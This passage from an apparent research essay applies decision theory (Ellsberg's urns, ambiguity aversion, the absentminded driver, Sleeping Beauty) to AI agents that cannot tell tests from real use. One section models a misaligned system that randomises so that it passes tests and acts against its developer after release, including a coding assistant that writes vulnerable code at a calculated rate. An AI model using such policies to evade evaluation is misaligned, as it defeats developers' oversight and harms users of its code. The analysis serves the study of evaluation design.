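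The agent's caution also depends on how much it already has. For a square-root agent that starts with nothing and takes two bets with one-unit prizes, unknown odds under a uniform prior make the bets worth about 0.08 units less than known odds would. If the agent already has 100 units, the difference falls to about 0.0004 units, because the square-root function is almost straight between 100 and 102. So for many concave utility functions, unknown odds in the next few tasks would barely affect an agent that has already completed a great many. An agent with exponential utility, however, would be equally cautious whatever its total.

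### Betting both ways

So far the agent has had to make the same bet in every run. If it can bet once each way, its preference reverses.

Suppose an agent draws one ball from each of two urns with the same unknown composition, betting on red for the first draw and black for the second. If p is the share of red balls, the agent wins both bets with probability p(1 − p) and loses both with the same probability. Under a uniform prior, the average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so each of these probabilities averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The agent therefore wins exactly one bet with probability 2/3.

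| Two bets | No wins | One win | Two wins | Square-root agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds, same colour twice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.805 |
| Known odds of one half | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.854 |
| Unknown odds, once each way | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.902 |

All three pay the same on average, and betting once on each colour has the least spread. Every risk-averse agent therefore likes this at least as much as betting on the known urns. The square-root agent would like the two equally if each bet on a known urn had a 0.535 probability of winning. Over ten draws, the variance of the number of wins is about 1.67 for alternating bets, 2.5 for known odds and 10 for betting on the same colour throughout.

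More doubt about p now helps the agent. If it is sure that every ball in the urns is the same colour but has no idea which colour, placing one bet on each colour wins exactly once and carries no risk. A risk-averse Bayesian that can alternate its bets would therefore seek out unknown odds. Halevy and Feltkamp accept this, and conclude that someone who follows a policy of always preferring the known urn is not fully rational even when the draws really are repeated.

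An AI agent could alternate if its runs carried a label unrelated to whether they were real, such as a job number, by taking the real option for odd numbers and the test option for even ones. When the runs look exactly alike, it has no such label, but it may still be able to choose at random. Picking between the real option and the test option with a separate fair toss in each run does as well as the coin option, as with the mixed bets on the urns.

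Randomising never does better than known odds with the same prize, but it is free. With two tasks, a uniform prior and no way to randomise, the square-root agent keeps the coin option until the prize on the other two options rises above 1.125. If it can randomise, it gives up the coin option as soon as that prize exceeds 1. The same is true of a maxmin agent that values a mixture as Gilboa and Schmeidler do, since the half-and-half mixture is also worth 0.5 to it. An AI of either kind that can randomise would have no reason to pay extra for known odds, and an observer who expected its caution to show up as a preference for the coin option would see no such preference.

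Often there is no opposite bet. In the proceed-or-ask problem, no action gains when the task is real and loses when it is a test. But the agent can still limit how often it takes the risk. Suppose the payoffs +1, −9 and 0 are money, and the agent has the mildly risk-averse utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.02x). Suppose also that the chance that a task is real is either 0.02 or 0.14, with equal probability, and is the same for every run.

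For a single run, the agent proceeds. If it must do the same thing in every run, it proceeds when there are up to 30 runs and asks when there are 31 or more. If it knew the chance was exactly 0.08, the average of 0.02 and 0.14, it would proceed however many runs there were. The extra caution therefore comes from not knowing the chance, which is the same in every run. If the agent can treat the runs differently, it proceeds in 15 of them and asks in the rest, even if there are thousands. A risk-neutral maxmin agent that considers both 0.02 and 0.14 possible values proceeding at 1 − 10 × 0.14 = −0.4, so it asks in every run, even when there is only one.

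### The absentminded driver

The remaining premise is about when the agent reasons. A plan that looks best in advance may look wrong to an agent with imperfect recall once it is carrying the plan out. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with a driver who sits in a bar planning his late-night trip home.

The driver has to take the second exit from the highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

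If he resolves always to exit, he gets 0, and if he resolves never to exit, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Let q be the probability that he drives on at any exit he reaches. His expected payoff is

q(1 − q) × 4 + q² × 1 = 4q − 3q²,

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In the bar, then, his best plan is to take each exit with probability 1/3.

Now he reaches an exit. If he made the trip many times under this plan, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of his arrivals at an exit would be at the first. He therefore gives the first exit a probability of 0.6. If he reconsiders q at this point, and assumes that he will use the new value at any later exit too, his expected payoff is

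0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3, so he now wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice as often as he had planned. His tastes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit. Yet a driver who used this new probability at every exit would get only 1 on average. The only plan he would not want to revise on the road is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated in advance.

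Piccione and Rubinstein offer a solution, which they call the modified multiself approach. The driver at an exit considers changing only what he does there, and assumes that he sticks to the plan at any other exit. If he exits now, he expects a payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he drives on, he expects 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best advance plan always passes this test, though an inferior plan may also pass, because some improvements require the agent to change several acts at once.

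They do not claim to have settled which way of reasoning is right, but they regard committing to the plan made in advance as "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, and that a careful analysis of the two stages finds no inconsistency.

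### Beliefs and choices that agree with the plan

Whether an agent inside one run agrees with the plan depends on how it forms beliefs about which run it is in and on what it thinks its choice affects.

Suppose an agent runs once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The agent knows this but cannot tell its runs apart. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem. Thirders say the agent should give tails a probability of 2/3, because on average two thirds of its runs follow tails. Halfers say the probability should stay at 1/2, because the agent was certain to run at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. They then divide that 1/2 equally between the two tails runs.

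The choice rules also come in two kinds. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its present act causes, so it treats its other runs' choices as fixed. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers everything its act is evidence for. If identical copies always choose alike, this agent expects every other run to do whatever it does now.

Thirding with causal choice and halfing with evidential choice are the two combinations, of the four, that fit the plan made in advance. With either one, the best plan passes the agent's test from inside a run, so if only one plan passes, it must be the best one. Piccione and Rubinstein's result covers the first combination, and Chen and colleagues credit a proof for the second to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall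 Games*, treat the two as the natural alternatives to planning in advance.

The other combinations can go wrong. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a simple example in which thirding with evidential choice fails, and it can be restated in terms of tests and real use. If a coin lands heads, the agent has one real task, and if it lands tails, the agent has two tests. The real option pays 5 in real use, and the test option pays 2 in each test. In advance, the real option is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 and the test option is worth ½ × 4 = 2, so the agent should plan to take the real option. Inside a run, a thirder values the real option at ⅓ × 5, or about 1.67. It gives tails a probability of ⅔ and reasons evidentially that, if the coin landed tails, it will collect the prize twice, so it values the test option at ⅔ × 2 × 2, or about 2.67. It therefore takes the test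 option, because it has counted the second test twice, once in its belief and once in its choice. The driver who wanted to exit more often made the same mistake.

For bundles, the choice rule alone can affect what the agent chooses. Suppose the square-root agent has exactly two runs that share p, has a uniform prior over p, and cannot randomise. The prize on the real and test options is raised to 1.01. Both runs take place whatever p is, so thirders and halfers agree. Before either run, taking the coin option in both has an expected utility of 0.854, against 0.809 for taking the real option in both, so the agent plans to take the coin.

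Inside a run, an agent that follows evidential decision theory makes the same comparison and keeps to the plan. An agent that follows causal decision theory assumes that the other run will take the coin option whatever it does itself. The two results are then independent whichever option it picks, so the unknown odds add no extra risk, and it prefers the real option for its slightly larger prize. Switching to that option raises its expected utility from 0.854 to 0.856. But the other run reasons in the same way, and when both switch, expected utility falls to 0.809.

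That outcome isn't stable either, since each run would then prefer to switch. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that their version of causal decision theory works badly for agents that cannot randomise, even in much simpler settings. If the agent can randomise, tossing a coin between the real and test options is both the best plan and a stable one, with an expected utility of 0.858. The preference for the coin option then disappears in the planning stage too.

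Within a single run, then, a risk-averse Bayesian still prefers known odds only if it treats its choice as settling all the runs, or if it carries out the plan. Developers may have some control over this. Chen and colleagues suggest that how an agent evaluates its choices could depend on its architecture, which a developer could select.

### Copies that are not exact

All this assumes the other runs are exact copies. A company may update its system between one run and the next, and the new version may only resemble the old one. Cooper and colleagues study this looser dependence, in which an agent's policy affects what it should expect others to do but does not fully determine it.

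Their example is a pair of twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason alike but not identically. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on any given occasion with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This formula gives exactly the behaviour of someone who ran three copies of Dorothea and made the majority's choice five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as though Theodora contained three copies of her. Theodora has to choose twice, which makes six copies in all, so a thirder in Dorothea's position thinks she has only a 1 in 7 chance of being the real Dorothea. With that belief, causal choice is once again compatible with the best advance plan.

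The trick works exactly only when the dependence takes the form of certain polynomials. Models with copies can approximate any continuous dependence as closely as one likes, and their best policies approach those of the original problem. When the dependence is discontinuous, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-location makes causal choice agree with the plan. So an AI's runs need not be perfect duplicates for the argument to hold, as long as a small change in one version's policy goes with a small change in the expected behaviour of the others.

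### How a shared policy restrains a risk-neutral agent

A shared policy can make an agent hold back even when risk aversion plays no part. Chen and colleagues' baseline model, in which tests and real use look alike, has the same structure as the driver's problem. A developer puts an AI system through N tests and releases it only if it takes the action she wants in every one. A misaligned system prefers a different action. In real use, it gains R if it takes that action and loses 1 if it takes the one the developer wants. Its actions in tests don't directly affect its payoff, and it gets 0 if the developer never releases it. For N = 1, its payoffs match those of a driver who gets 0 at the first exit, R at the second and −1 at the motel.

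The agent must use the same probability, g, of taking the principal's action in every run. It passes all the tests with probability gᴺ, so its expected payoff is

gᴺ × [(1 − g) × R − g] = gᴺ × [R − (R + 1)g].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With one test and R = 1, g is ½ × ½ = 0.25. If the agent always took its own preferred action, the principal would never release it. If it always took the principal's preferred action, it would pass the test and then lose 1. Mixing the two actions gives the agent an expected payoff of 0.125.

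| Tests, N | Gain from its own action, R | Chance of taking the principal's action in each run | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.818 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.891 | 0.00001 |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave better in each run, but they also give it more chances to fail, and the second effect is always larger. With enough tests, the principal almost certainly catches it. An aligned agent takes the principal's action every time and passes.

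The principal can also use leniency to get good behaviour from a misaligned agent after release. Suppose she gains G when the agent takes her action in real use and loses 1 when it does not. If G × R is greater than 1 and she can commit to her rule in advance, she does best with many tests and a pass mark just below R/(R + 1). For R = 9 and G = 1, that is just under 90 per cent. The misaligned agent then takes her action about 90 per cent of the time and almost always passes, so her average gain is about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

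The misaligned agent in this model is risk neutral, and it knows the number of tests and the rule for release, so it faces no unknown odds. It holds back because it must use the same policy in the tests as in real use, and it has to pass the tests to be released. If a developer finds that an AI behaves more cautiously when many runs depend on one policy, the developer therefore cannot conclude that the AI is risk averse or ambiguity averse.

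Adding risk aversion can even weaken the restraint. If R = 1 but the agent weighs each unit lost as heavily as three units gained, it acts as if R were 1/3, and with one test its chance of taking the principal's action falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The agent most wants to avoid having to take her action after release, so it would rather risk failing the test.

The result depends on how the agent reasons. Chen and colleagues assume that it either commits to a policy in advance or uses a combination of belief and choice that agrees with such a policy. For one test and R = 1, a thirder with causal choice agrees with the advance policy. It gives its present run a probability of 0.8 of being the test and values each action at 0.2, so it has no reason to change its policy. An agent that combined thirding with evidential choice would settle on g = 1/6. It would restrain itself less than the best plan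 requires and get an expected payoff of 0.111 instead of 0.125.

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the company that runs its coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gains 1 each time it delivers vulnerable code after release. In their simplest case, it gains nothing from secure code, so it is indifferent between writing secure code after release and never being released. Its best policy is to write vulnerable code in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has about a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests, after which it delivers ten pieces of vulnerable code on average, compared with 10,000 if there were no tests.

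In this version the assistant has a total over many runs, so risk aversion matters. If its utility were the square root of the number of vulnerable pieces it delivered, it would write them roughly half as often. It would get through the tests almost 60 per cent of the time and then deliver about five vulnerable pieces. Risk aversion would make the misaligned assistant less harmful after release, but also harder to catch beforehand. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a simple model. If a system could do harm in ways that the tests fail to detect, it would not follow from the model that enough tests could reduce the harm from misaligned systems to almost nothing.

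## What a Bayesian does in a single isolated problem

So far, a Bayesian has had reason to prefer known odds only because other bets depended on the same unknown. The hard case is an agent that faces a single task, knows its choice affects nothing else, and has no more reason to think the task is real than a test. A Bayesian that values only the payoff then sets p at one half and is indifferent between the real option, the test option and the coin. A maxmin agent whose range for p is 0.2 to 0.8 strictly prefers the coin.

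An indifferent Bayesian may still choose the coin every time, so the two agents differ only in how much they would give up for its known odds. The Bayesian would give up nothing, while the maxmin agent would give up to 30 percentage points.

### A small chance that the bet is not alone

Halevy and Feltkamp relax the hard case slightly. Their agent thinks its choice will settle two bets on urns with the same composition with probability β, and only one bet otherwise. A risk-averse agent is indifferent between the known and unknown urns if its choice settles one bet, but strictly prefers the known urns if it settles two. It therefore chooses the known urns for any β above zero.

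Halevy and Feltkamp's Corollary 1 covers any two options that meet the dominance condition and that the agent values equally, both alone and in bundles. For every positive β, the agent prefers a mixture of the two to either one. The proof needs only their earlier theorem and the independence axiom. In their account, the bundles break a tie: an agent that develops one rule for situations it regards as similar will settle on the rule that does better in bundles, because single bets give it no reason to prefer another.

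Few agents can be certain that a problem is isolated, so the corollary applies widely. But Halevy and Feltkamp add in a footnote that the premium for known odds falls as β does. For the square-root agent with a uniform prior and prizes of $100, it falls almost in proportion:

| Chance that the choice settles two bets | Premium for known odds, in percentage points | Prize on the unknown urn at which the agent switches |
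|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 | $112.50 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $107.62 |
| 10% | 0.47 | $101.85 |
| 1% | 0.05 | $100.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | $100.02 |

At 1 per cent, the agent will bet on the unknown urn if the prize is 20 cents larger. It will also do so if its beliefs slightly favour one colour, for example if it expects 50.1 per cent of the balls in that urn to be red.

The possibility that a task belongs to a much larger bundle does not necessarily make a Bayesian much more cautious. The agent with exponential utility had a premium of 29 points when it was sure that its choice settled 100 tasks. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the task is alone, its premium drops to about a hundredth of a point. In a bundle of 100 it expects about 20 prizes even at the bad odds, and to this agent 20 prizes are almost as good as 80. The difference between one prize and nothing matters to it far more,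 but that is all a single task decides, and on a single task it is indifferent between known and unknown odds. So the utility function that brought the Bayesian closest to maxmin behaviour produces almost no caution here. Corollary 1 explains why a Bayesian might prefer known odds, but not why anyone would give up much to get them.

### A rule that fits most problems

Ellsberg's subjects were offered a single draw, and many would have paid a good deal to make it from the known urn. Halevy and Feltkamp explain this by arguing that people apply a rule they learned from bundles to the single draw. They take the idea from the economists Ronald Heiner and Robert Aumann.

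In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), Heiner argues that agents who cannot reliably tell which situation they are in do better with a small repertoire of actions suited to common situations, even though they then lack actions that would help in rare ones. The repertoire should shrink as the agent's uncertainty grows.

Aumann's *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* distinguishes an act-rational agent, who picks the best act in each situation, from a rule-rational agent, who follows a rule for each kind of situation that works best on the whole but not necessarily every time. His main example is the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide $100, and a second person, who will never meet the first, either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. People usually reject an offer of $20, even though accepting it would leave them better off. Aumann attributes this to a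 rule against letting others push you around, which serves people well in ordinary life. They follow it through feelings such as pride and the wish for revenge. He argues that evolution shapes behaviour to fit usual cases, not contrived ones. On this account, a bet on a stranger's urn is also a contrived case, and unease about unknown odds, like pride in the ultimatum game, is a feeling that leads people to follow a rule that usually serves them well.

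Whether such a rule is worth keeping depends on how well the agent can spot the exceptions. Suppose the unknown urn pays $102 and the known urn $100. Switching to the unknown urn raises the square-root agent's expected utility by about 0.05 if the choice covers one bet, but lowers it by about 0.41 if the choice covers two. Making an exception for single bets therefore raises expected utility overall only if the agent correctly identifies more than eight of them for every pair it mistakes for a single bet. Otherwise, it does better to avoid the unknown urn every time. This defence of the rule fails once the unknown urn pays more than $112.50, because the agent should then choose it for pairs as well.

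This justifies having the rule, or building it into an agent that often misjudges its situation, but not following it in the hard case, where the agent knows that the bet is isolated. Halevy and Feltkamp show that avoiding unknown odds is rational for bundles, but they say that carrying the rule over to a single draw may be a result of limited reasoning "or just irrational", due to inertia or error.

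If the preference for known odds is an error, people should drop it when someone points it out, but some of Ellsberg's most careful respondents, including Savage, thought their choices over and wanted to keep them. Halevy and Feltkamp suggest, when discussing the ultimatum game, that people who never consciously chose a rule will not consciously abandon it. That may well be why the preference survives reflection, but it gives a reflective person no reason to endorse the preference.

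A rule can also help in the exceptional case itself if other people know about it. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) studies the strategic advantages of following a rule that treats different games alike when an opponent may observe this. Someone known to reject low offers in the ultimatum game will get better ones. This advantage could arise in Ellsberg's problem only if the person who fills the urn or offers the bet responds to the bettor's reputation.

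### An offer from someone who may know more

The person offering a bet may also have information about the odds that the person considering it lacks. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that much apparent ambiguity aversion is a Bayesian's sensible response to this possibility. The offer itself is evidence about the odds, and it usually counts against accepting the bet.

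In his main example, two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win an election. The first thinks the chance is 75 per cent, the second thinks it is 25 per cent, and a ticket that pays $1 if the Republican wins costs 50 cents. Each also receives a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more likely if the Republican is going to win. If the first person ignored what the second might know, he would buy the ticket on any signal of 0.25 or more. But the second person will sell only if her own signal is low enough, and once he allows for that, he buys only on a signal of 0.5 or more. A signal of exactly 0.5 is uninformative, so at that point her willingness to sell alone cuts his estimate from 75 to 50 per cent. If the two had started at 60 and 40 per cent, they would never have bet with each other at any price.

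Morris shows that when signals vary smoothly, each person will buy at a low enough price, sell at a high enough one, and do neither in between, which looks just like ambiguity aversion. When only a few signals are possible, behaviour can be odder. In another of his examples, a person with discouraging private news would buy a ticket at 70 cents, refuse it at 60, but buy it at 55, because at 60 cents the seller sells only when she also has bad news.

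An evaluator who designs a task for an AI agent may know whether the task is real when the agent does not. Suppose she offers the agent a choice between the coin option and either the real option or the test option. With probability 0.2 she wants the agent to fail, and she then offers the real option only in tests and the test option only in real use. Otherwise she picks at random which of the two to offer. The agent starts out thinking real use and a test equally likely. If she offers the real option, the agent uses Bayes' rule to lower its probability that the task is real to 0.4. If she offers the test option, it lowers its probability of a test to 0.4. The agent takes the coin either way, and would do so even if the coin paid only 41 per cent of the time. A maxmin agent whose probabilities of real use range from 0.4 to 0.6 would make the same choices.

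Suspicion can therefore produce a large premium in a single problem, with one prior and ordinary expected utility, because the agent forms different beliefs after different offers. This can't happen when the evaluator offers all three options at once. Her offer then reveals nothing about the task, and the chances of real use and a test again add up to 1, so at least one of them is no worse a bet than the coin. Morris accepts that someone free to bet on either colour from either of Ellsberg's urns learns nothing from being asked, and ought to obey Savage's axioms. He suggests that people who don't are misapplying a useful habit of suspicion, which makes his account of the original experiment another case of rule rationality.

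Being free to pick either side protects the agent only if the evaluator cannot predict its choice. A developer can predict an AI system's choice by first running an identical copy. Suppose an evaluator who wants the agent to fail does this, then makes the task a test if the agent will choose the real option and real if it will choose the test option. If the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to facing such an evaluator, each option wins with probability 0.4, and a Bayesian strictly prefers the coin to both. Savage's framework excludes this case because it assumes that an agent's choice does not affect which state it is in. If the agent can toss its own fair coin to choose between the real and test options, the evaluator cannot predict the choice, and the agent wins half the time without the coin option.

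Hidden information is a weaker explanation for an agent's caution when nobody stands to gain from the agent's mistake. For example, if a faulty set-up has connected a test to live systems, no one picked the task with the agent's choice in mind. Even where there is an opponent, the economist Truman Bewley doubted that people are so suspicious, since they usually seem very fond of their own decisions. Morris proposes a way to tell whether an agent refuses because of hidden information or ambiguity aversion. If an observer can explain each refusal only by supposing that the other side knows something different each time, the agent is probably averse to ambiguity itself. An example would be an AI agent that turned down both the real and the test option for the same task, when the evaluator had already fixed the task and offered both together.

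### Chances as goods

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) keeps the agent's beliefs the same and changes what it values. He holds that people care about their chances of getting something as well as about getting it. For instance, having a lottery ticket that doesn't win seems different from having had no ticket. If so, chances may have diminishing marginal value, as money does. Going from no chance of a prize to a one-third chance can then be worth more than going from a two-thirds chance to certainty.

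The agent assigns the value φ(x) to a chance x of the prize. It values an option by averaging φ(x) over the possible states, weighted by the probability it gives each state. Bradley applies this to a small version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with one red ball and two others that are each black or yellow. The agent thinks the three possible compositions are equally likely. The last column gives the value of each bet if φ is the square root function.

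| Bet | Chance if two are black | Chance if one is black, one yellow | Chance if two are yellow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.798 |

The agent bets on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as many people told Ellsberg they would. These choices don't depend on there being a second draw or on the agent suspecting a trick.

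For bets on a single prize, this rule is the smooth ambiguity model, as Bradley acknowledges. Klibanoff and colleagues interpret φ as the agent's attitude to not knowing the odds, while Bradley interprets it as a measure of how much the agent wants each chance of the prize.

Bradley argues that his agent still maximises expected utility in Savage's sense. Savage's theory requires each outcome's description to include everything the agent cares about. Losing a bet on red is then "nothing, after a one-third chance", and losing a bet on black when there are no black balls is "nothing, without ever having had a chance". Under these descriptions, the two bets in each pair no longer have the same outcome when a yellow ball comes up, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply and the agent cannot violate it. The agent does reject John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory that a chance x of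 a prize is worth x times as much as the prize. Bradley thinks everyone must give up that theory, give up Savage's, or call Ellsberg's respondents irrational. Most decision theorists take one of the last two positions.

His agent therefore has Bayesian beliefs and maximises expected utility over outcomes that include chances, unlike the Bayesian of the hard case, which values only the payoff.

The richer outcomes make the theory harder to test, because a theorist who may add to an outcome whatever an agent seems to care about can reconcile any choice with the sure-thing principle. The theory makes predictions only if φ stays the same from one problem to the next. Choices between known chances of one prize cannot reveal φ, because every increasing φ gives the same ranking. An observer has to estimate φ from some choices under unknown odds and test it on others.

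Bradley identifies cases where his account and a dislike of missing information lead to different predictions. When the bets are on losses, the same information is missing, so people who dislike missing information should still prefer the known odds. People who care about chances might feel differently about chances of a loss than about chances of a gain, and Bradley cites several experiments in which subjects favoured the unknown odds. He also considers the economist Larry Epstein's example of bets on the urn's composition. The composition fully settles who wins these bets, so φ has no intermediate chances to act on. Bradley therefore predicts that people will not avoid ambiguity here, whereas a dislike of missing information should affect these bets as much as any others.

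It is also unclear what counts as a chance. Bradley requires only that chances are features of the world, which could be frequencies or physical tendencies. If the evaluator will decide by lot whether the task is real, with an unknown chance of 0.2 or 0.8, the square-root φ makes the real option as good as a known chance of 0.45. If she has already decided, one could say that the chance of real use is now either 1 or 0, which makes the real option only as good as a known chance of 0.25 and raises the premium from 5 points to 25. If chances are frequencies, however, the chance is still 0.2 or 0.8 and the premium stays at 5 points. The agent has the same information before and after the evaluator decides, so an observer can't predict its behaviour without first settling the philosophical question of what a chance is.

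Bradley's agent may have a preference that doesn't serve the person relying on it. Suppose it can send a report by a route that works 46 per cent of the time, or by one whose unknown chance of working is either 0.2 or 0.8 and which it expects to work 50 per cent of the time. It would choose the first route. The person waiting can then expect to get the report less often, and may not care what chance it had of arriving when it doesn't arrive. Bradley argues that rationality permits an agent to value chances in this way but doesn't require it, so a developer would need some further reason to build one that does.

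## Announced lotteries, new evidence and deliberate vagueness

With enough tasks in the bundle, some risk-averse Bayesians will give up almost as much to get known odds as a maxmin agent will. To tell the two apart, an observer can change what the agent knows about where the odds come from, give it new evidence before it chooses, or let someone else keep the terms of the task vague.

### One coin for the batch or one for each task

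Halevy and Feltkamp propose adding a third urn to Ellsberg's two. An announced lottery that treats red and black alike determines how many of the third urn's 100 balls are red, and the agent bets before learning the result. In the extreme case, a fair coin flip determines whether the balls are all red or all black.

A maxmin agent with a single bet treats this lottery urn like the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applies ordinary expected utility to announced odds, including the reduction of compound lotteries, so only the overall chance of red matters, and that is one half. The agent prefers either urn to the unknown one.

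A Bayesian that expects two draws ranks the known urn first and then the others from least to most spread out in their possible compositions. With the extreme lottery urn, it has an even chance of winning both bets or neither. The square-root agent's expected utility is 0.707 for this urn, 0.805 for the unknown urn under a uniform prior, and 0.854 for the known urn. The agent ranks the lottery urn last, despite knowing much more about it than about the unknown urn, because it dislikes winning or losing both bets together.

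An agent can dislike the lottery urn without bundling its problems, though. A smooth ambiguity agent that applied its concave function φ to the announced compositions would dislike it even for a single draw. Uzi Segal's agent, which replaces probabilities with decision weights, is instead indifferent between the known urn and the extreme lottery urn, because the draw adds no uncertainty once the coin has settled the composition. Experimenters have since offered people urns of this kind.

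An evaluator can create the same difference with a batch of tasks. Suppose an AI agent must take the real option in all ten tasks of a batch, and receives 1 for each task that is real. The evaluator might announce that she tosses a coin for each task to decide whether it is real, or that a single toss decides the whole batch. She might also draw a chance p for the batch by an announced lottery, then use it to decide each task separately. The table gives the sure total that each agent values as much as the batch.

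| How the evaluator decides which tasks are real | Square-root Bayesian | Maxmin agent with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fair coin for each task | 4.86 | 5 |
| Fair coin sets p at 0.4 or 0.6 for the batch | 4.80 | 5 |
| Fair coin sets p at 0.2 or 0.8 for the batch | 4.23 | 5 |
| One fair coin makes the whole batch real or a test | 2.50 | 5 |
| No announcement (uniform prior, or a range for p of 0.2 to 0.8) | 4.17 | 2 |

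How the evaluator randomises matters a great deal to the square-root Bayesian. It would prefer a separate draw for each task, even with only a 28 per cent chance that the task is real, to one fair coin flip for the whole batch. The maxmin agent's response depends only on whether the evaluator announces anything.

An agent that cares about the difference is not necessarily Bayesian. A maxmin agent whose utility is the square root of its total is also risk averse about known odds, so it too values the fresh coins at 4.86 and the batch coin at 2.50. The two agents differ in how they compare the batch coin with no announcement. With no announcement, this maxmin agent values the real and test options at 1.68 each, so it prefers the batch coin to both.

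No risk-averse Bayesian can have that preference, whatever its prior and however large the batch. It must expect either the real tasks or the tests to make up at least half of the batch. A bet on that kind of task pays at least as much on average as the batch coin, and the coin's all-or-nothing payoff is as spread out as a gamble with its average can be. The batch coin therefore serves the same purpose for bundles as the coin option did for a single task. A maxmin agent with a narrow range for p might not prefer the batch coin either, so the test can rule out a risk-averse Bayesian but not maxmin preferences.

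Announced odds can also make the maxmin agent the bolder of the two. The mildly risk-averse Bayesian in the proceed-or-ask problem has the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.02x) over money. In this example, the evaluator announces an 8 per cent chance of real use. If she makes a separate draw for each task, this Bayesian proceeds however many tasks there are. If a single draw settles the batch and the agent must act the same way throughout, it proceeds when there are one or two tasks and asks when there are three or more. A maxmin agent with linear utility values proceeding at 0.2 per task under either kind of draw, so it proceeds, even though it asked when it knew only that the chance lay between 0.02 and 0.14.

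If an evaluator announces only that 8 per cent of tasks are real, that is therefore enough information for the maxmin agent with linear utility, but the Bayesian also needs to know whether a single draw determines if the tasks are real or each task has its own draw.

### Preferring not to look

A Bayesian never prefers to avoid free information when only its own decision is at stake. It can always ignore the news and choose as it would have without it. If it updates by Bayes' rule, it changes its choice only when the change is an improvement by the standard it used before the news arrived. It might prefer to stay ignorant, though, if other people would treat it differently for knowing.

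A maxmin agent can prefer ignorance even when nobody else is involved. As before, the coin's chance of heads, h, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a winning 50-cent ticket returns $1.10. This time the agent may buy only one ticket, and a separate, fair coin decides whether that ticket wins on heads or tails.

If the agent must accept or refuse before it sees the fair coin, its chance of winning is one half whatever h is, so the ticket is worth 5 cents and the agent accepts. If it looks first, it faces either a heads ticket or a tails ticket, each with a worst-case loss of 6 cents, so it refuses and gets nothing. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents to keep the fair coin covered.

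A risk-neutral Bayesian that puts h at 0.6 would pay to look. Buying without looking is also worth 5 cents to it. If it looks first, it buys a heads ticket, which is worth 16 cents, and refuses a tails ticket, so it gains 8 cents on average.

An AI agent could have the same reason not to check something. Suppose it has to deliver a report, and a fair coin has decided whether the live channel or the test log is open. The live channel works only if the task is real, and the test log works only if it is a test. The agent can send the report by the open route or hand it to a person, which is worth a sure 0.4. If its range for p, the probability that the task is real, is 0.2 to 0.8, sending the report without checking which route is open is worth 0.5. Once it knows the route, sending could be worth as little as 0.2, so it hands the report over for 0.4. Since 0.4 is less than 0.5, it prefers not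 to check. A Bayesian with p = 0.3 checks, uses the test log if that is open and otherwise hands the report over, which is worth 0.55 on average.

The maxmin agent takes a new minimum after each result. In advance, it judges both tickets by the same value of h, and any change in h that makes one ticket worse makes the other better. After the fair coin lands, it judges the heads ticket by h = 0.4 and the tails ticket by h = 0.6, the worst value for each. Its best plan was to accept, but it abandons that plan whichever way the coin lands. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

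The agents also value news differently, even when neither would refuse it. Suppose each agent faces one task with the real, test and coin options, and can learn the exact value of p beforehand. A Bayesian that thinks p is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 expects to win with probability 0.65 with the news, up from 0.5 without it. The maxmin agent with the same range puts no value on the news, because in the worst case p is 0.5 and knowing that doesn't improve its chance of winning.

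### Three ways to deal with the conflict

A dispute over whether these consequences discredit ambiguity aversion has centred on an example with a three-colour urn. One third of the balls are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on black or red, and receives 10 if the ball drawn is either the colour it bet on or yellow.

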